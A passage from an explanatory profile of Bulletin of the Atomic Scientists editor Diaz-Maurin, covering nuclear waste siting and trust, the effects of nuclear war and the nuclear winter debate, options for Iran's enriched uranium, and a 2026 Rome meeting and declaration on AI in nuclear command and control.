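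In West Cumbria, in northwest England, a local partnership came closer to what ENTRUST proposes. Its members examined the scientific and technical issues, involved stakeholders and talked with many residents. In 2012 they reported no major obstacles to continuing to take part in the search for a site. The next year, two councils voted to continue but one voted against, which ended the process, according to the European Geosciences Union's blog. This area, too, was used to the nuclear industry because it has the Sellafield reprocessing site.

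So deliberation doesn't guarantee agreement, and a rule that waits for consensus lets any participant stop a project. If the process exists to find out whether a community is willing, it worked even without agreement. SciPod's *Understanding Trust, Mistrust, and Distrust in the Nuclear Sector* (2023) presents research on how mistrust and distrust can be constructive in nuclear policy. For instance, a suspicious council may make a developer show evidence that a trusting one wouldn't ask for.

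One can also argue that technical obstacles matter more than trust. Finland had a willing community for 26 years before it had an operating license, and the last part of the wait was for technical review. The government first wanted the regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 and got it in August 2026. During its review, the regulator found uncertainties in the safety case and still had to analyze their effects on long-term safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into the project since 2000. Goodwill couldn't have replaced that work. Still, the technical work delayed the Finnish repository without stopping it, whereas one council's vote ended the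 search in Cumbria.

Legal obstacles are harder to separate from trust, because distrust often causes them. Congress banned high-level waste from WIPP to reassure New Mexico, which feared that the site would attract other kinds of waste once it opened. Nevada sued over Yucca Mountain after Congress chose the site against the state's wishes. In both states, a technically sound proposal to change the rules would face the same distrust.

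France may be the better test of building trust into a design. The law requires Cigéo to be reversible so that later generations can change the plan or remove the waste, and engineers must design the tunnels and containers to allow this. The inquiry commission asked for stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and the reviews of reversibility, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). Local and environmental groups still oppose the project.

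## His work at the Bulletin on nuclear war, Iran and AI

Diaz-Maurin writes articles for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and edits those by outside authors. The Bulletin lists him as the contact for tips and pitches on nuclear affairs, so he probably has some say in which outside articles it publishes.

Diaz-Maurin edits other people's articles for the Bulletin as well as writing his own. In May 2026, he edited *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, in which Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued that the war in Iran had increased nuclear risk because President Trump shows many of the psychological traits that can lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. The web page's metadata lists Slovic and McDermott as authors in one field and Diaz-Maurin as author in another, so a shared link may credit him with their argument. He also edited an article on radiation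 protection by the physicist Frank von Hippel that month. Editors often publish arguments they don't share, so neither article is evidence of his own views.

### *Nowhere to Hide*

In the summer of 2022, New York City released a 90-second video advising residents to get inside, stay inside and follow the news after a nuclear attack. Diaz-Maurin opened *Nowhere to Hide*, which the Bulletin published that October, with this video and pointed out that people within the blast radius would have no house to go into. The article describes the effects of nuclear weapons from the first microseconds to the state of the oceans decades later. The Bulletin later added a Chinese version, *无处藏身*.

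His main example is a 300-kiloton warhead, equivalent to 300,000 tons of TNT, exploding above a city. American Minuteman III missiles carry warheads of this size. The nuclear reactions give off gamma rays and neutrons for less than a second. X-rays then heat the surrounding air into a fireball more than 600 meters across, which can cause first-degree burns 13 kilometers away. The hot air pushes outward as a blast wave, which carries about half of the weapon's energy and can destroy most houses out to 4.7 kilometers. As the fireball rises and cools, radioactive remains of split atoms drift downwind and fall, sometimes over thousands of square kilometers. In a city like New York, more than a million people would die within 24 hours and about twice as many would be seriously injured.

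He took these figures from standard references and simulators, and they are mostly uncontroversial, but two of them are confusing together. He wrote that direct radiation can kill more than a mile away, but also that people within 460 meters would receive 500 rem, a dose that is usually fatal without treatment. The shorter distance probably assumes an explosion so high up that even people directly below are far from it. He gave it in his passage on fallout, although a dose that depends on distance from the explosion is almost certainly from direct radiation. The discrepancy doesn't matter much in practice because, as he noted, heat and blast would kill nearly everyone within that distance.

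He took two scenarios for whole wars from the scientific literature. In one, India and Pakistan explode 100 small weapons over each other's cities. In the other, the United States and Russia use 4,400 larger ones, the most a 2002 treaty would have let them deploy in total. A later treaty set a lower limit, but Diaz-Maurin argued that about 3,000 of today's more powerful warheads could do similar damage.

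| Effect | India and Pakistan | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 of 15 kilotons | 4,400 of 100 kilotons |
| Direct deaths | 27 million | at least 360 million |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Fall in average global temperature | 1°C | 8°C |
| Loss of ozone | 25 percent | 75 percent |

The bottom three rows depend on fire. Burning cities produce black soot, which absorbs sunlight and heats up. The warm smoke rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and heating the air around it, which destroys ozone. The ground below gets colder and drier. In the smaller war, rainfall in the Asian monsoon region drops by 40 percent.

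The soot estimates come mainly from Owen Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues, who have studied the subject for decades. They also modelled a middle case, in which India and Pakistan have up to 250 weapons each by 2025 and a war between them puts as much as 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The projected arsenals were too large, since outside estimates for 2025 were around 170 or 180 weapons each.

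The oceans would cool and recover more slowly. Diaz-Maurin cited a 2022 study by Cheryl Harrison and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia lowers ocean temperatures by about 6°C within three or four years. Growth of the algae that feed most sea life falls by nearly half within months. Changes in the Arctic Ocean could last thousands of years.

His last and most quoted figure comes from Lili Xia and colleagues, who estimated in 2022 that about 5.3 billion people could starve within two years of a war between the United States and Russia, roughly fifteen times as many as the weapons would kill directly. That is most of humanity, though short of the "almost everyone" in his subtitle. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* presents this estimate as the worst case. The number of deaths would depend heavily on whether countries keep trading food,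 and Diaz-Maurin wrote that they might hoard it or find their ports blocked by sea ice.

### How severe would nuclear winter be?

Scientists still dispute nuclear winter, though Diaz-Maurin presented it as a theory that they once disputed and that better climate models now support. Climate models give fairly similar results for the effects of 5 or 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, but researchers disagree about how much soot would get there.

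Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere than Toon and Robock had assumed. Their 2018 and 2019 papers conclude that a regional war is unlikely to cause nuclear winter, according to the source notes of the educational video channel Kurzgesagt. Robock and Toon replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that real cities could produce firestorms, in which many fires merge and drive smoke much higher. The disagreement is mostly about how much fuel a modern city contains, how its fires would behave and how much of the smoke would be removed by rain.

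The best real-world evidence comes from wildfires. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose as the sun heated it, as the theory predicts, and models reproduced this well. But the Australian smoke contained only about 0.02 million tonnes of pure soot, by Diaz-Maurin's figures. Even the smaller nuclear war he describes would need to produce 250 times as much. The wildfires are therefore good evidence that smoke can lift itself, but very little evidence of how much soot burning cities would produce.

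His sources leaned toward one side. Robock or Toon wrote or co-wrote 14 of the 29 items in his reference list, and he thanked Robock for help. The list includes one early critic, the physicist Edward Teller in 1984, but omits the 2018 Los Alamos paper. A general reader would come away thinking the debate was settled.

A 2025 report by the US National Academies on the environmental effects of nuclear war is more cautious and doesn't estimate deaths, according to energyskeptic's blog post *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, whereas other researchers have put them at one to five billion. The 5.3 billion figure is best understood as what could happen if the high soot estimate is right and the food system then fails badly. The case that nuclear war would be a catastrophe doesn't depend on that figure, since *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, a Physics Today paper by Toon, Robock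 and Richard Turco that Diaz-Maurin relied on, estimates that direct effects alone would kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Iran's enriched uranium

By 2026 Diaz-Maurin was writing about an ongoing war. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck Iran's underground nuclear sites about ten days later. Before the attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to Fortune (2026), that is enough for roughly a dozen warheads if enriched further. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States considered sending troops to deal with the uranium.

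*Trump may send US troops to neutralize Iran's highly enriched uranium*, the March 2026 article on his Stanford page, warns that none of the options is good and calls the problem "self-induced". The delay before the American strikes had given Iran time to move material and possibly to reinforce its tunnels with concrete, so Washington didn't know for certain afterward where the uranium was or what condition it was in.

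More bombing was one option, but much of the uranium was probably in tunnels at the Isfahan nuclear complex, so deep that conventional bombs might not destroy it. If the bombing only buried the uranium, Iran could dig it out.

The other main option was a ground mission to seize the cylinders. Iran stores the material as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed and forms a toxic, corrosive acid on contact with moisture in the air. A damaged cylinder could poison the soldiers handling it. Too much highly enriched uranium close together, especially near water, can also start an accidental chain reaction, known as a criticality. The soldiers would have to manage both dangers in a war zone. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* raises the same problems and adds that the risk of attack grows if troops have to dig for the cylinders first.

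Once the troops had the uranium, they could fly it out or dilute it there. Diluting 441 kilograms from 60 percent to 5 percent, a normal level for reactor fuel, would take between five and six tonnes of natural uranium and equipment to mix the two as gas or liquid. Diluting it to just below 20 percent would take about 0.9 tonnes of natural uranium, but if the troops then left it behind, Iran would have most of the enrichment work already done.

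Doing nothing was also risky, because Iran's new leaders might recover the uranium and build a weapon. So the warning that there were no good options was reasonable, though a government can't learn from a list of bad options which one is least bad.

Later that month he looked into where the uranium had gone. A satellite photograph from 9 June 2025, four days before the first attack, showed a truck with 18 containers outside a tunnel entrance at Isfahan. He concluded from it that Iran had probably moved up to 540 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there, possibly its entire stock (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). That is 30 kilograms per container, so the figure is probably the containers' capacity, and the photograph can't show what was in them.

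His work on the containers also affects the assessment of a raid. According to *The Uranium Containers* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, he considered several types, including a protective outer container weighing ten tonnes or more. The blogger, who had needed to guess at the containers in an earlier critique of a raid, pointed out that such protection would largely remove the risk of a chain reaction. It would also make the load much harder to fly out.

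The United States had not announced a raid by mid-November. *Iran Sealed Uranium Cache and Placed Mines Amid Fears of US Operation* (Lillis, Winkie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military considered one in mid-May and judged the risk too high. Iran then collapsed more tunnels and mined entrances, which would slow anyone trying to reach the uranium, including Iran. Trump explained the decision by saying "I didn't want to be Jimmy Carter", a reference to the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, in which eight US service members died. *Trump's Carter Nightmare in Iran* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, treats this as a sign that he recognized the limits of force. But the idea came back in July, when ynet Global's *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026) relayed a New York Post report that a mission could need thousands of troops.

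Negotiation hasn't solved the problem either. On 11 November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran wouldn't give up "a single atom" of enriched material, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no peace agreement. Two days later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a confidential IAEA report on another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors see. Inspectors haven't returned to any of the bombed sites. The military's decision in May supports the article's pessimism about a raid, and the article's worry about leaving the uranium in place remains just as relevant.

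### *AI for peace*

In July 2026, Diaz-Maurin and his colleague John Mecklin reported from Rome on a meeting about AI and nuclear war. The Vatican hosted the first two days, 14 and 15 July, at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, and more than 200 people took part, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). On 16 July, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration at Rome's city hall.

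In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) warn that AI could act so fast in a nuclear crisis that it leaves people little room for judgment. They add that it could also make a crisis more likely by strengthening destabilizing cyberattacks and producing disinformation almost instantly. For example, attackers might disable a country's warning systems, and its leaders might take the outage for the start of an attack. A fake video of a president announcing a strike could spread before anyone had checked it.

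Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin called the meeting the first time such a large and diverse group had addressed the two risks together, and thought it "could have real impact". They argued that the Vatican could bring together people that perhaps nobody else could. The physicist Brian Schmidt, one of the laureates, told them he might reach a million people while the pope could reach two billion. The pope's reach is a good reason to expect publicity, but the governments that own nuclear weapons would still have to change their policies.

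The laureates' own statement, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), goes further than the journalists' description. It warns that AI in nuclear systems may replace human judgment as well as rush it. It also warns that AI will probably cause mass job losses, which will sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states. Its signatories want an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which governments manage nuclear weapons and order their use. They say an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. They also call on nuclear-armed states to review how well their forces would withstand AI-assisted interference.

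Much of the declaration is about AI companies. The signatories want developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable for how well the models follow them. They call for shared mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. They oppose fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, unless people can monitor and stop it. They also want negotiations toward the complete elimination of nuclear weapons on an agreed timetable.

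These demands come from the declaration's signatories. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported on it sympathetically but may not agree with every point, and because they wrote the article together, readers can't tell which judgments are his. The article is good evidence that he takes the effect of AI on nuclear risk seriously, but not that he holds a position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

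### Could AI make nuclear command and control safer?

The proposed treaty would ban "reckless" uses, and Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, also reports the demand that way. This wording suggests that other uses are acceptable, so negotiators would have to decide which uses count as reckless.

There is a reasonable case for using AI in some parts of nuclear command. When satellites or radars detect a possible missile launch, officers check whether it is real, brief the head of government and, if ordered, send instructions to the forces. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader may have only a few minutes to decide. Software that quickly compared data from many sensors could catch a false alarm sooner and leave more time to think. AI could also look for intruders in military networks and find faults in old code.

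Warning systems have produced false alarms. In 1979, a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe the warning, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

The 1983 case can support either side of the argument. A better system might have recognized the sunlight and raised no alarm. But if a system that people trusted more had made the same mistake, Petrov might have found it harder to overrule. Developers also have no real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, only tests and simulations, so they can't know how it would perform during an attack.

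Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't remove this danger. If software chooses which data the president sees and which responses are listed, the president may formally make the decision but be unable to question much. The declaration's phrase "meaningful human control" covers this problem better than its rule about the final launch decision, but it is harder to write into a treaty and verify.

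The uses of AI that are easiest to defend are probably those where a mistake would only cause a delay or an unnecessary inspection. Searching a network for intruders is a good example, if people review what the software finds before acting on it. Recommending a nuclear strike is the hardest use to defend. Warning systems fall in between, because a missed attack and a false alarm could both be disastrous.

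Saving time with AI might not help for long, because if each side expects the other to move faster, both may plan to respond faster and lose the extra minutes. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), an account of the meeting by a scientists' disarmament organization, describes the nuclear order as fundamentally flawed and open to disruption by new technology. One remedy in the declaration, which doesn't depend on how good AI becomes, is for nuclear states to stop planning to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. Their leaders could then wait to find out whether an alarm was real, if enough of their weapons would survive an attack.
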